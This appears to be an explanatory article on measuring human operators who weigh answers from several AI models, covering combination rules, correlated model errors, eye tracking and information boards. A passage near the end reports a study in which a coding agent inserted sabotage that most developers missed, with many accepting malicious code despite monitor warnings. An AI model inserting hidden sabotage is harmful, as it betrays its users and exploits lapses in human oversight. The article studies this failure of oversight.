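# How to Measure the Human Operator Who Uses Several AI Systems at Once

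## The operator as one part of a system of several AI models

An operator is the person who receives the outputs of one or more machines and makes the decision. For most of the history of research on operators, these machines were gun sights, alarms, autopilots and industrial controllers. They now also include AI models, and a person can put the same question to several of them. A multi-model system is any arrangement in which two or more models give outputs on the same case and a person or a rule turns those outputs into one decision. Developers routinely measure the models in such a system. Methods for measuring the operator exist in human factors, which studies people at work with machines, and in human-computer interaction.

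Suppose a bookkeeper asks three language models whether a client's small firm has to register for a sales tax this year. Two answer yes. The third answers no and cites an exemption that the others don't mention. If she sides with the two, she may be treating their agreement as evidence, but that agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, a problem called correlated errors. If she sides with the third, she may have read about the exemption and found it convincing. Nobody can tell from her final answer alone why she chose it, or whether she opened the third model's answer at all.

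Software makers now sell the use of several AI models at once as a feature. GitHub's *Pick your agent* (2026) describes how developers can assign three coding agents, Copilot, Claude and Codex, to one task and compare their solutions. Cursor (2026), which makes a code editor, added a command that runs the same task on several models. The user then picks the best result or asks for parts of different results to be merged.

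Microsoft offers two versions for office research, and they divide the work with the reader quite differently. The announcement by gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, describes a mode called Critique, in which one model drafts a report, a second reviews and improves it, and the reader gets a single text. In the other mode, Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, a further model summarises where the two agree and diverge, and the reader gets everything. Microsoft leaves the last move in Council to the user, who can choose one report or combine them. The announcement gives test results for Critique: on 100 research tasks, with a language model as grader, it scored 7.0 points above the best system in the benchmark's original paper. There is no such figure for Council. A grader could score the two reports, but the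 quality of the outcome also depends on what a reader makes of them, and to find that out somebody has to measure readers. (How many people use Council is another matter. At its launch Microsoft opened it only to members of an early-access programme.)

### Four steps and the data they leave

The bookkeeper's work divides into reading, weighing, combining and deciding.

Reading covers what she looks at and for how long. A log of opened answers and scrolling records some of this, and an eye tracker records more. If she reads only the summary in Council, her source is the model that wrote it, and the two reports hardly matter. Reading also takes time. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, the software developer Willison (2025) named his own reviewing speed as the natural bottleneck when several coding agents run at once.

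Weighing is harder to observe. A source's weight is its share of influence on the operator's final judgement, and researchers cannot measure it from a single case. They need many cases in which the models' outputs vary, to see whether the final answer changes more with one model's output than with another's. The operator's own account of which models she relied on is separate data and may not match the measured weights.

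Combining is the rule, explicit or not, that the operator uses to turn the models' outputs into one judgement. She might count votes, follow one favourite model and ignore the rest, or average the answers if they are numbers. A researcher can infer the rule from cases where the models disagree. An operator who counts votes sides with two models against one, whichever model dissents, while an operator with a favourite follows it even when it is in the minority. Written work gives more direct evidence, because a researcher can match passages in the finished report or program to the models they came from.

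In deciding, the operator acts on her judgement. The bookkeeper may think it only 40 per cent likely that the firm has to register, and still advise registration because a needless form takes an afternoon and a missed one brings a penalty. Two operators can therefore combine the same outputs in the same way and decide differently. This step produces the most accessible data: the answer, the time it took, and any confidence rating the researcher asks for. If the model is an adviser, meaning that the operator is free to reject its recommendation, the answer also shows whether she followed it.

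An operator may take these steps in a different order, such as settling on an answer after the first model and reading the other two for reassurance. The analyst separates the steps mainly because failures at different steps need different fixes. An operator who never opened the third answer may need a different screen, while one who read it but gave it no weight may need to know how often that model is right.

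### From steering to supervising

The habit of describing a person as one part of a system goes back to the Second World War. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a review of the years 1940 to 1985, begins with cockpits, gun-aiming systems and radios whose designers had often ignored whether an operator could read the displays or reach the controls. Governments brought psychologists and physiologists into their laboratories to fix this, and the work was nicknamed "knobs and dials engineering".

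Engineers soon wanted equations for the operator as well. When a gunner tracks a target, he sees the error and moves a control, which turns the gun and changes the error he sees. An engineer cannot predict whether this loop will settle or swing back and forth without equations for the gunner as well as for the motor and the gun. According to Sheridan, Tustin in Britain in 1944 and an American team in 1947 published the first models of the human operator of tanks and aircraft that used the same kind of equations as models of the machines. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who died in 1945, set out the general theory in two papers published in 1947 and 1948. Their subtitles describe the operator as "an engineering system" and man as "an element in a control system".

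Such an element has an input (the error on the display), an output (the movement of the hand), a delay and an error rate. Craik thought that people correct in separate bursts, with pauses between, and later work has measured the pauses. *Visuo‐manual tracking* (Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people following a target stopped responding to new information for 200 to 500 milliseconds at a time. A simple linear equation fails to predict part of the hand's movement from the input, and researchers had usually attributed this remainder to random noise in the senses and muscles. Gollee and colleagues asked how much of it could be explained without noise, by the operator sampling the input only now and then. The bookkeeper's inconsistency from one question to the next could likewise come from skipping answers rather than from randomness in her judgement.

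Other methods borrowed from outside psychology suit the operator of several AI systems better than the steering equations do. Sheridan recounts that in the 1960s psychologists adapted signal detection theory from radar and sonar to people who have to detect a signal in noise, and began to judge human decisions against Bayesian probability calculations.

Machines then took over much of the steering. A simple case in the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) is the home thermostat, which holds a temperature within limits that a person sets. In industrial systems of this sort, the operator could still switch to manual control. Sheridan compares the mature form, supervisory control, to the relation between a manager and a subordinate. The person states goals and constraints, the machine carries them out, and the two stay in communication. In the last stage of this development,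 one person supervises several processes at once. The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation may expand problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them, and described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach.

Each machine in Sheridan's last stage runs its own process, whereas the bookkeeper's three models all do the same job. The closest earlier version of her problem is in the cockpit. Kuchar's *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (1998) divides an aerospace system into six boxes: the environment and process, sensors, alerting logic, displays, the human operator, and controls. Two independent alerting systems may both check for high ground ahead. Kuchar observed that if one warns and the other does not, the pilot needs some basis for deciding which to believe, and that training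 in how each system works may provide it. He did not examine what happens inside the operator's box, because his subject was architecture and algorithms, not human factors.

### The objection that person and machine form one unit

The operator may appear as a box in a system diagram but doesn't have fixed properties, because people who get used to a machine change both their own behaviour and how the machine is used. According to Sheridan, McRuer and his colleagues reported in 1965 that operators in manual control adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that person and machine together behave in roughly the same way from one machine to the next. If a designer doubles the sensitivity of an aircraft's controls, a practised pilot will roughly halve their hand movements. A measurement of the pilot alone would therefore hold for only one aircraft, and Sheridan concludes that researchers should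 model the person and machine together.

Experimenters still see operators change their strategy in this way. In *The impact of varying cursor latency on visuomotor tracking*, people followed a target with a cursor that suddenly began to lag further behind the hand. They shifted to larger, slower movements with small corrections added, and lost accuracy early in adapting.

In the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed this idea into a programme called cognitive systems engineering. They held that a person and a machine form one cognitive system, which the analyst should study as a whole because its behaviour does not follow from a list of its parts. Hollnagel and Lind likewise define the problem of control so that it covers a human decision-maker, a computer, or the two sharing responsibility, and they remark that shared responsibility raises philosophical problems.

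The objection is a strong one against any study of the bookkeeper. Suppose a researcher finds in January that she gives the third model little weight. In February it catches an expensive mistake, and by March she follows it more than the others. She also rewords her question when the answers conflict, so she partly shapes the outputs she has to combine. Any weight the researcher reports describes her with those models, on that screen, in that month.

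Researchers can measure the operator as one part of a system without designing the system to treat the person as a part. Similarly, a physiologist can measure the heart during exercise without assuming that it works alone. Researchers can see how an operator adapts only by measuring the operator's contribution with more than one machine, and McRuer's finding is partly a claim about how that contribution changes.

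The performance of the whole system also doesn't show how much the operator contributes. Suppose the bookkeeper and her three models together get 80 questions out of 100 right. The models' majority answer may have been right on 80, and she copied it every time. Or it may have been right on 70, and she corrected ten more answers than she made wrong. A firm that replaced her with a script that takes the majority vote would lose no correct answers in the first case and ten in the second.

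A measurement also doesn't determine what to build. If operators override good advice when they are tired, an employer could give them fewer models, more time or no models at all. The objection does mean that when researchers report a weight or a rate of following, they should also report which models and display the operators used and how much practice they had. One measurement is not enough while people are still learning the system.

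### First answer, advice, final answer

To measure the influence of advice, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered without it. In the judge-adviser design, the participant therefore gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The researcher calculates reliance (how often or how strongly the operator follows advice) from the difference between the two answers.

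In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used the design in an online experiment with 348 participants. Each participant read a short profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then received advice from one, three or five AI systems, each with a short explanation, before predicting and rating again. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of branching tests, and a language model put the reasons for their answers into sentences.

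The predictions concerned whether someone in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year around 1994, whether a defendant reoffended within two years, and whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. All three come from existing datasets that record the outcome. These outcomes are the ground truth, the correct answers known independently of the participant and the advisers, and they let Tsuchiya and Baba choose trees that were right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases. Without ground truth, a researcher can still measure reliance but cannot identify overreliance (following wrong advice) or underreliance (overriding right advice). The users of Council will often be in that position, because there is seldom a set of known correct answers to check a research report against.

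With a single adviser and a yes-or-no question, the cases where the operator's first answer differs from the advice are the informative ones, because exactly one of the two is right. Suppose there are 40 such cases and the adviser is right in 20. One operator switches to the advice in 16 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 4 of the 20 where it is wrong. A second operator switches in 10 of each. Both follow the advice half the time, so their reliance is equal, but only the first shows any discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

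Each adviser's influence is harder to measure when an operator has several. Tsuchiya and Baba showed participants the members of a panel one after another and took a final answer only at the end, so a single change of answer has to be attributed among three or five advisers. To separate their effects, a researcher has to vary which advisers agree with each other. Tsuchiya and Baba also found that high consensus in a panel fostered overreliance, while a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

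The design also has drawbacks. It makes people commit to an answer before they see any advice, which the bookkeeper never did, and they may then defend that answer. Tsuchiya and Baba also had participants pick out the features that each AI had highlighted, to check that they were paying attention. That is sensible in an experiment on advice, but it means the results describe people who had to attend to every adviser. In an office, reading the advice is the step most likely to fail.

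Reliance is behaviour, while trust is an attitude, what the operator believes or feels about how dependable a source is. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. An operator can rely on a source without fully trusting it, or trust a source and still not use it. Kuchar describes a ground-proximity warning that sounds before the newer system designed to warn first, perhaps because of an error in the newer system's terrain database, and suggests that the pilot may not fully trust the warning. A sensible pilot might still pull up. The bookkeeper might rate the third model as the best of the three but skip its answers because they run to four pages. The confidence ratings that Tsuchiya and Baba collected measure participants' confidence in their own predictions, not their trust in the advisers.

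## How an ideal operator would combine the same outputs

Suppose a researcher follows the bookkeeper for a year and finds that the third model has a weight of 20 per cent in her answers. The researcher can't yet tell whether that is too much or too little. The bookkeeper is underusing the third model if it is the most accurate of the three, but 20 per cent may be too much if it mostly repeats the first model's mistakes. To judge the weight, the researcher needs to know what someone who made the best possible use of the same outputs would conclude. The ideal combiner calculates this from the models' outputs, the accuracy of each model and the extent to which their errors coincide.

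### Numerical estimates

Suppose the bookkeeper asks three models to forecast a client's turnover. None of their forecasts tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of the error (roughly, its typical size) is 10,000 dollars for the first model and 20,000 for each of the others. The ideal weights are proportional to 1/variance, where the variance is the standard deviation squared. The first model's variance is a quarter of the others', so the weights are two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. The combined forecast has a typical error of about 8,200 dollars. A plain average has a typical error of 10,000, the same as the first model alone.

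Independence is a strong assumption, and the weights change a good deal without it. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of five decades of research, Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to weight a pair of forecasts so that the combined error varies as little as possible, and Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger sets in 1974. It requires the covariance matrix Σ. This is a square table with each source's error variance on the diagonal and, in the other cells, the covariance of two sources' errors, which is large when they tend to miss in the same direction. The weights are

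w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones and the denominator makes the weights add up to one. If all the covariances are zero, the formula reduces to 1/variance.

For two sources, *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives the first one's weight as (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂), where σ₁₂ is the covariance of their errors. Suppose the errors of the first two turnover models correlate at 0.5. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, the variances are 100 and 400 and the covariance is 100, so the first model's weight is 300/300, or 1. The second model's weight is therefore zero, and an operator is right to ignore it. At a correlation of 0.8, its weight would be minus one third. The second model then tends to magnify the first one's errors, so if its forecast is the higher of the two, both are probably too high and the best estimate lies below them. Few operators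 would think of going below both forecasts, but leaving the second model out would only raise their typical error from 8,900 to 10,000 dollars.

These formulas also assume that the sources are right on average. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 openly available models 529 estimation questions. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the sources share, so an ideal combiner has to correct each source for known bias before weighting it. Fortuna and Bertalanič learned such a correction from questions with known answers. It removed the overall bias but left the errors on particular questions as large as before.

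### Yes-or-no answers

Odds make yes-or-no answers easier to combine. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time is right nine times for each time it is wrong, so its answer multiplies the odds of that answer by nine. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The operator starts with the log of the prior odds of yes, which are the odds before consulting any model, then adds log(p/(1−p)) for each source that answers yes and subtracts it for each source that answers no, where p is that source's accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this is the best possible rule when the sources err independently and their accuracies are known.

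Suppose the bookkeeper's three models are independent and right 90, 70 and 70 per cent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the strongest model answers yes and the two weaker ones answer no, the strongest adds 2.20 to the log odds of yes and each of the others subtracts 0.85. That leaves 0.50, or odds of about 1.65 to 1, so the strongest model is right in about 62 per cent of such cases.

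| Pattern of answers | How often it occurs | Chance that the strongest model is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45% | 98% |
| One weaker model dissents | 42% | 90% |
| Both weaker models dissent | 13% | 62% |

A majority vote does worse here than the best model alone. The vote is right when all three models are right (44.1 per cent of cases), when the strongest and just one other are right (37.8 per cent), and when only the two weaker ones are right (4.9 per cent). Its total is 86.8 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for an operator who always follows the strongest model. The ideal combiner also scores 90 per cent, because the weaker models never outweigh the strongest and only change how sure the operator should be.

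The calculation treats the operator's own judgement as one more source. If the bookkeeper alone is right 75 per cent of the time and she agrees with the two weaker models, the odds shift to about 1.8 to 1 against the strongest. Her agreement makes their answer the more likely one whenever her own accuracy is above 62 per cent. She has to form her view before she reads the outputs, or the calculation counts the models twice. The first answer in the judge-adviser design provides such a view.

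The prior can matter as much as any model's answer. If only one in four of her clients has to register, and the strongest model answers yes while the other two answer no, the chance that this client must register drops from 62 to 36 per cent.

A single accuracy figure isn't always enough to weight a source correctly. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* points out that a source can make two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives, and that majority voting is often not the best rule when their rates differ. Suppose a cautious model answers yes for 95 per cent of the firms that have to register and for 40 per cent of those that don't. Its yes multiplies the odds that a firm has to register by only 2.4 (95/40), while its no multiplies the odds against by 12 (60/5). An operator who gives little weight to the model's yes and a lot to its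 no is therefore weighting it correctly, although her behaviour may look inconsistent.

Some models give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tests several rules for combining these probabilities on 15 language models, including the common rule of averaging their log-odds. If two models both give 80 per cent, averaging gives 80 per cent, while adding the log-odds, starting from an even prior, gives 94 per cent. Adding is right if each model has separate evidence, but if the second merely repeats the first, the operator should average.

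### How many independent opinions there are

Repetition also changes the result for the three models that are 90, 70 and 70 per cent accurate. If the two weaker models are really one model under two names, their shared answer counts only once, and the strongest model is right 79 per cent of the time when it disagrees with them. The majority vote now always matches the pair's answer, so its accuracy drops from 86.8 to 70 per cent.

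Most real models fall somewhere between independent sources and copies. If k estimates are equally good and each pair of errors correlates at r, the variance of their average is (1+(k−1)r)/k times the variance of one estimate. Independent estimates would have 1/k. The k estimates are therefore worth

k / (1+(k−1)r)

independent ones, a figure known as the effective number of sources. Five estimates with r = 0.5 are worth about 1.7, and no number of further estimates like them would be worth more than 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

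Recent measurements show that leading language models often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with a known correct choice. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56 (uncertainty range 0.42 to 0.68), which made three models from three companies equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine somewhat older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The mean error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine models with independent errors, each right about 68 per cent of the time, would have been right in 99.99 per cent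 of the cases where they all agreed. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included sentences on which they disagreed.

In forecasting, the overlap is even larger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. By the formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. On Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions, answers from different models correlated at 0.59 and repeated answers from the same model at 0.91. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7 per cent.

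When models get the same question wrong, they also tend to give the same wrong answer, which matters to an operator who counts votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against a third by chance, and more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were both wrong chose the same option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models in that benchmark scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5.

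A researcher who uses one of these correlations should check how it was calculated. For the same 67 models and mathematics problems, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between right-or-wrong scores and an estimated 0.78 between the continuous quantities assumed to underlie them. Pairwise correlations also don't show how often all sources fail at once. All 67 models missed 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with the 2.3 per cent predicted from their pairwise correlations. An operator who picks among the models' answers will get those 17 wrong.

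The effective number doesn't measure accuracy either. On the same 400 cases, Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of five small open models, each prompted in two ways. Those ten judges were worth 3.75 independent ones, far more than the three leading models, but their majority was right only 60 per cent of the time (with ties scored as wrong), compared with 93 per cent for the leading models. A low correlation with other sources raises the weight that a reasonably accurate source deserves. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that Grok 4 ranked third on its own among the forecasting models but was the hardest to replace in the combination, because its forecasts correlated least with the rest.

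### When equal weights are safer

The ideal weights depend on accuracies and correlations that someone has to estimate. Suppose the bookkeeper has checked 20 answers from each model. A model whose true accuracy is 70 per cent will often score between 60 and 80 per cent on 20 questions, and its log-odds weight at 80 is more than three times its weight at 60. The 90 per cent model has about one chance in eight of getting all 20 right, in which case the rule would give it infinite weight and the bookkeeper would have to ignore the other models.

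Long before language models, economists found that estimated "optimal" weights often forecast worse than equal weights, which *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed it to error in estimating the weights. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), they found that estimated weights can vary so much that they end up further from the true optimum than equal weights would. Equal weighting is therefore safer when the sources are of similar quality and the record is short. If the sources are equally accurate and independent, it is also the best rule for yes-or-no answers, because every source then has the same log-odds of being correct.

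Equal weighting still isn't safe in general. With accuracies of 90, 70 and 70 per cent, it lowers accuracy by more than three percentage points, and an operator with a few hundred checked answers would see the gap. Douven fitted weights for 15 language models on 160 past prediction-market questions and tested them on 94 later ones. The learned weights gave more accurate probabilities than any single model and all the simple averages. The models ranged from small ones that run on a desktop computer to the leading commercial systems, and they differed widely in quality, so there was more to gain from unequal weights than in a typical panel of economic forecasts.

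An operator who weights three models equally may be lazy, or she may be making a sensible choice when she has only 20 checked answers to go on. Before calling her weights wrong, the researcher has to know how much experience she had with the models.

### Efficiency

Weights show where an operator departs from the ideal but not how much the departure costs. For that, researchers compare results, and they need a measure of performance that a general fondness for answering yes can't distort. Signal detection theory has one, sensitivity, written d′. It expresses how well a person or machine separates the cases where yes is correct from those where no is correct, whatever their readiness to say yes. A d′ of zero is guessing. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, equates a d′ of 1 with about 69 per cent correct and a d′ of 2 with about 84. (Researchers estimate it from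 the rates of correct and mistaken yes answers.)

Efficiency is the squared ratio of observed to ideal sensitivity:

efficiency = (d′ observed / d′ ideal)²

Squaring the ratio makes efficiency easy to interpret, because the squared sensitivities of independent sources add. Three independent models with a d′ of 1 each allow an ideal d′ of √3, or 1.73. An operator who reaches a d′ of 1.41 has an efficiency of two thirds, the same as if she had combined two of the models perfectly and ignored the third.

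Correlation between sources lowers the ideal operator's sensitivity. For equally sensitive sources, Sorkin's formula gives the square of that sensitivity as the squared sensitivity of one source multiplied by the same k/(1+(k−1)r) as before, where r is now the correlation between the sources' graded judgements. If the three models correlate at 0.5, the best possible d′ is 1.22. An operator who reaches it is perfectly efficient, but a researcher who wrongly assumed independence would report her efficiency as 50 per cent and look for a fault in her performance.

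Sorkin and his colleagues measured efficiency in teams of 5 to 15 people who watched noisy graphical displays and decided together whether a signal was present. Efficiency was 0.8 or higher in some conditions. It fell as teams grew because members put less effort into their own displays, though they still combined one another's judgements well. Another experiment was closer to the bookkeeper's situation: each participant worked alone and received estimates from 3 to 17 simulated team members. Efficiency no longer fell as teams grew, and the weights participants gave the estimates were close to ideal.

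Unlike leading language models, those simulated advisers were independent. When Sorkin's group gave participants two sets of advisers with equal total value, participants leaned slightly but reliably towards the set whose members were individually more sensitive and agreed more with each other. The experiment varied both properties together, so it can't show how much of the preference was due to the agreement. The result is still a reason to test operators with correlated sources before assuming that they will weight language models as well as participants weighted independent advisers.

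### Costs, time and unknown accuracies

The ideal combiner produces a probability that does not account for the costs of acting on it. If a needless registration costs a client 50 dollars and a missed one costs 450, the bookkeeper should register the firm whenever the chance that it must register is above 10 per cent. When the strongest model answers no and the two weaker ones answer yes, that chance is 38 per cent, so she should register the firm even though the strongest model is probably right. A researcher who scores only correct answers would count this as a mistake.

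Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking computer programs and verifying facts, and then asked how many approvals a committee should require. Setting that number according to the models' error rates and how serious wrong approvals and wrong rejections were reduced the average loss by 13 per cent compared with a majority vote. Accounting for correlated errors as well increased the reduction to 16 per cent. *Forecast combinations* cites work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights for combining numerical forecasts also depend strongly on how much worse it is to miss in one direction than in the other.

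The calculation also ignores the time spent reading. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the prior odds are even, an operator who reads only the 90 per cent model makes the same decisions as the ideal combiner in a third of the time. Reading the other two is worthwhile only if she can use the extra confidence, as she can when missing a registration would be a serious error.

Judging the operator against ideal weights is unfair if she doesn't know how accurate each system is. The researcher calculates those weights afterwards from all the correct answers, while the operator may have had feedback on twenty cases or none. A second calculation that uses only the feedback she had received by each point is a fairer standard for her judgement. The difference between the two results shows how much she lost through lack of information, which she could not have recovered by weighting the outputs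 better.

The ideal combiner uses only the models' answers, but an operator can also check the evidence behind them. The bookkeeper, for example, can look up the exemption that the third model cites. In the Colombian law benchmark, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, while the majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, so an operator who can recognise a correct argument could gain a lot. If such an operator's efficiency comes out above 1, the researcher has not necessarily made an error, because the operator may have used evidence that the calculation did not include.

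## Measuring what operators read and how much effort it takes

The ideal combiner uses every output, but an operator can combine only the outputs she has read. Researchers therefore need to record what she reads as well as what she answers. They also need to measure how much effort the reading takes, because an operator who finds three outputs tiring to read may soon read only one.

### Eye tracking

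An eye tracker records where on a screen a person is looking. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes one kind in which two infrared lights illuminate the eyes, a camera in front of the screen captures the reflections, and software uses them to calculate the point of gaze.

A reader's eyes jump from spot to spot and stop briefly at each. Researchers call these stops fixations and identify them from the gaze positions an eye tracker records. *GenAIReading* (2025), a study of a digital textbook with AI-generated images and summaries, recorded 90 positions a second. Its software began a fixation when nine positions in a row (100 milliseconds) fell within 50 pixels of one another, and added further positions as long as they stayed within 80 pixels.

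The researcher then marks areas of interest on the screen, such as a rectangle around each model's answer, and assigns every fixation to an area. Dwell time is the total duration of the fixations in one area. Other measures in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) include how many areas a person visited before first looking at a given area, whether they skipped it on a first pass, and where the next fixation landed. The researcher can use the last measure to count transitions, the moves from one source to another.

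Suppose two bookkeepers each spend a minute on each of three answers. One reads them from top to bottom and makes two transitions between answers. The other goes back and forth nine times between the passages in the first and third answers that disagree about the exemption. Both have the same dwell times, but only the second bookkeeper appears to have compared the answers.

Longer answers get longer dwell times simply because they have more words, and *GenAIReading* compared ratios between areas rather than durations for a similar reason. Dwell times also vary widely between people. *Designing for Understanding* (2026) tested three layouts for a privacy policy. With the text behind tabs, the mean dwell time was 5.9 seconds and the standard deviation was 16.3, so a few patient readers could shift the mean substantially. The tabbed layout had the lowest mean of the three, yet a rank-based test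 found significantly shorter dwell times for a layout with highlighted passages. Counting fixations added little, because the count correlated with dwell time at 0.98. The order of reading was more informative. People mostly read the plain text from top to bottom, but skipped and jumped between sections when it was behind tabs.

Radiology offers a good example of eye tracking with a decision aid. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues recorded radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI support. According to Hall (2025), 12 radiologists took part and the set contained 150 mammograms. cancer.fr (2025) gives these results:

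| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation time in the lesion region | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Share of the breast area fixated | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time to first fixation in the lesion region | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The radiologists also separated cancers from normal cases better with the AI. Hall reports a 4 per cent gain in the area under the curve, which is based on how suspicious each case looked to them. The shares of cancers they caught and of healthy cases they cleared did not differ with the AI, so the aid may have changed their degree of suspicion more than their final decisions.

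Gommers and colleagues conclude that the radiologists searched more efficiently. The results are also consistent with the radiologists leaving part of the search to the AI, in which case they would pay less attention than before to a cancer that the AI missed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing coverage in the cases where the AI was wrong.

The gaze pattern can also change with the display. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study in which software drew boxes on chest X-rays, readers again spent longer looking at the lesion. But they also found it sooner, took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs. So a result from one aid is a poor guide to how the bookkeeper will read three answers in a browser.

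Even a clear drop in the time operators spend looking at a panel is ambiguous. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) compared how long operators of simulated drones fixated on each panel with and without decision support. With the support, they spent less time on the panel that showed the health of a convoy. They may have understood the panel faster or neglected it, and only a test of what they knew about the convoy could show which.

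### Information boards

An information board hides the outputs and makes the operator open them one at a time. Psychologists who study decisions have used a computer version, Mouselab, since the 1980s. The screen shows a grid of closed cells. On a board for the bookkeeper, each row could belong to a model and each column to an attribute: the model's answer, its reason, the rule it cites and its stated confidence. A cell shows its content only while the pointer is on it, and the program logs when it opens and closes. One question might produce this log:

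| Opened at | Cell | Open for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Model 1, answer | 1.2 s |
| 1.5 s | Model 2, answer | 1.0 s |
| 2.8 s | Model 3, answer | 1.4 s |
| 4.6 s | Model 3, reason | 6.5 s |
| 11.4 s | Model 3, rule | 9.0 s |
| 20.8 s | Model 1, rule | 3.1 s |

She compared the three answers, read the dissenting model's case, and then checked which rule the first model had cited. The third model's cells were open for 16.9 of the 22.2 seconds, or 76 per cent. She never opened the second model's reason, so it could not have influenced what she thought of that model.

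The log also shows whether she searched by source or by attribute. A move along a row stays with one source, and a move along a column compares sources on one attribute. Researchers summarise the search as

(source moves − attribute moves) / (source moves + attribute moves)

which is +1 for someone who finishes with each model before opening the next, and −1 for someone who only compares models attribute by attribute. The log contains two source moves and three attribute moves, for an index of −0.2. Zero isn't neutral on this board. From any cell there are three others in the same row but only two in the same column, so someone who picked among those five cells at random would average +0.2.

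The index matters because operators notice disagreements more easily when they search by attribute, comparing the models on one point at a time. An operator who reads one model's whole case before opening the next has to remember the first to compare them. But an operator who searches by attribute and reads only the answer column can only count how many models gave each answer.

The board shows more reliably than an eye tracker that something went unread, because nobody can read a closed cell. But it also changes the behaviour it records. Opening a cell takes more effort than a glance, so people may look at less than they would on an ordinary screen. A four-page report doesn't fit in a cell, so someone has to split it into attributes before the experiment, which is part of the work the bookkeeper normally does herself.

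Neither method shows that an operator used the output they looked at. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described staying active in an exchange with an AI without necessarily thinking about its content, and one said that even a long interaction could be mindless. These are self-reports, but they are a good reason not to treat long dwell times or many opened cells as evidence of careful checking.

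Evidence from programmers is stronger. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code and reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. An eye tracker could have recorded a fixation on each of these alerts even though the developers gave them little thought.

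Very short dwell times are easier to interpret because they can rule out a full reading. Long and colleagues cite figures of about 3,200 words for the output of one coding-agent task and about 238 words a minute for adult reading speed. At that speed, reading everything would take more than 13 minutes, so a developer who approves the result after one minute can't have read most of it. To find out whether an operator used what she did read, the researcher still has to measure how much weight she gave it.

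### Weather forecasters at work

Weather forecasters have long done work similar to the bookkeeper's. They read several numerical models of the same atmosphere and combine them into one forecast by a deadline. Researchers have often studied them in the forecasters' offices, using methods that record both what they look at and how they reason between glances.

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a set of methods for describing the thinking a job requires. The handbook *Protocols for CTA* covers methods ranging from observing work patterns to the Critical Decision Method, in which an interviewer takes an expert back through a difficult case. In *The MURI Uncertainty Monitor (MUM)*, Jones and Joslyn had four Navy forecasters on Whidbey Island think aloud while writing an airfield forecast, which was due every six hours. They recorded the forecasters' voices and screens, split the transcripts into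 numbered statements, then coded the statements and grouped them by goal.

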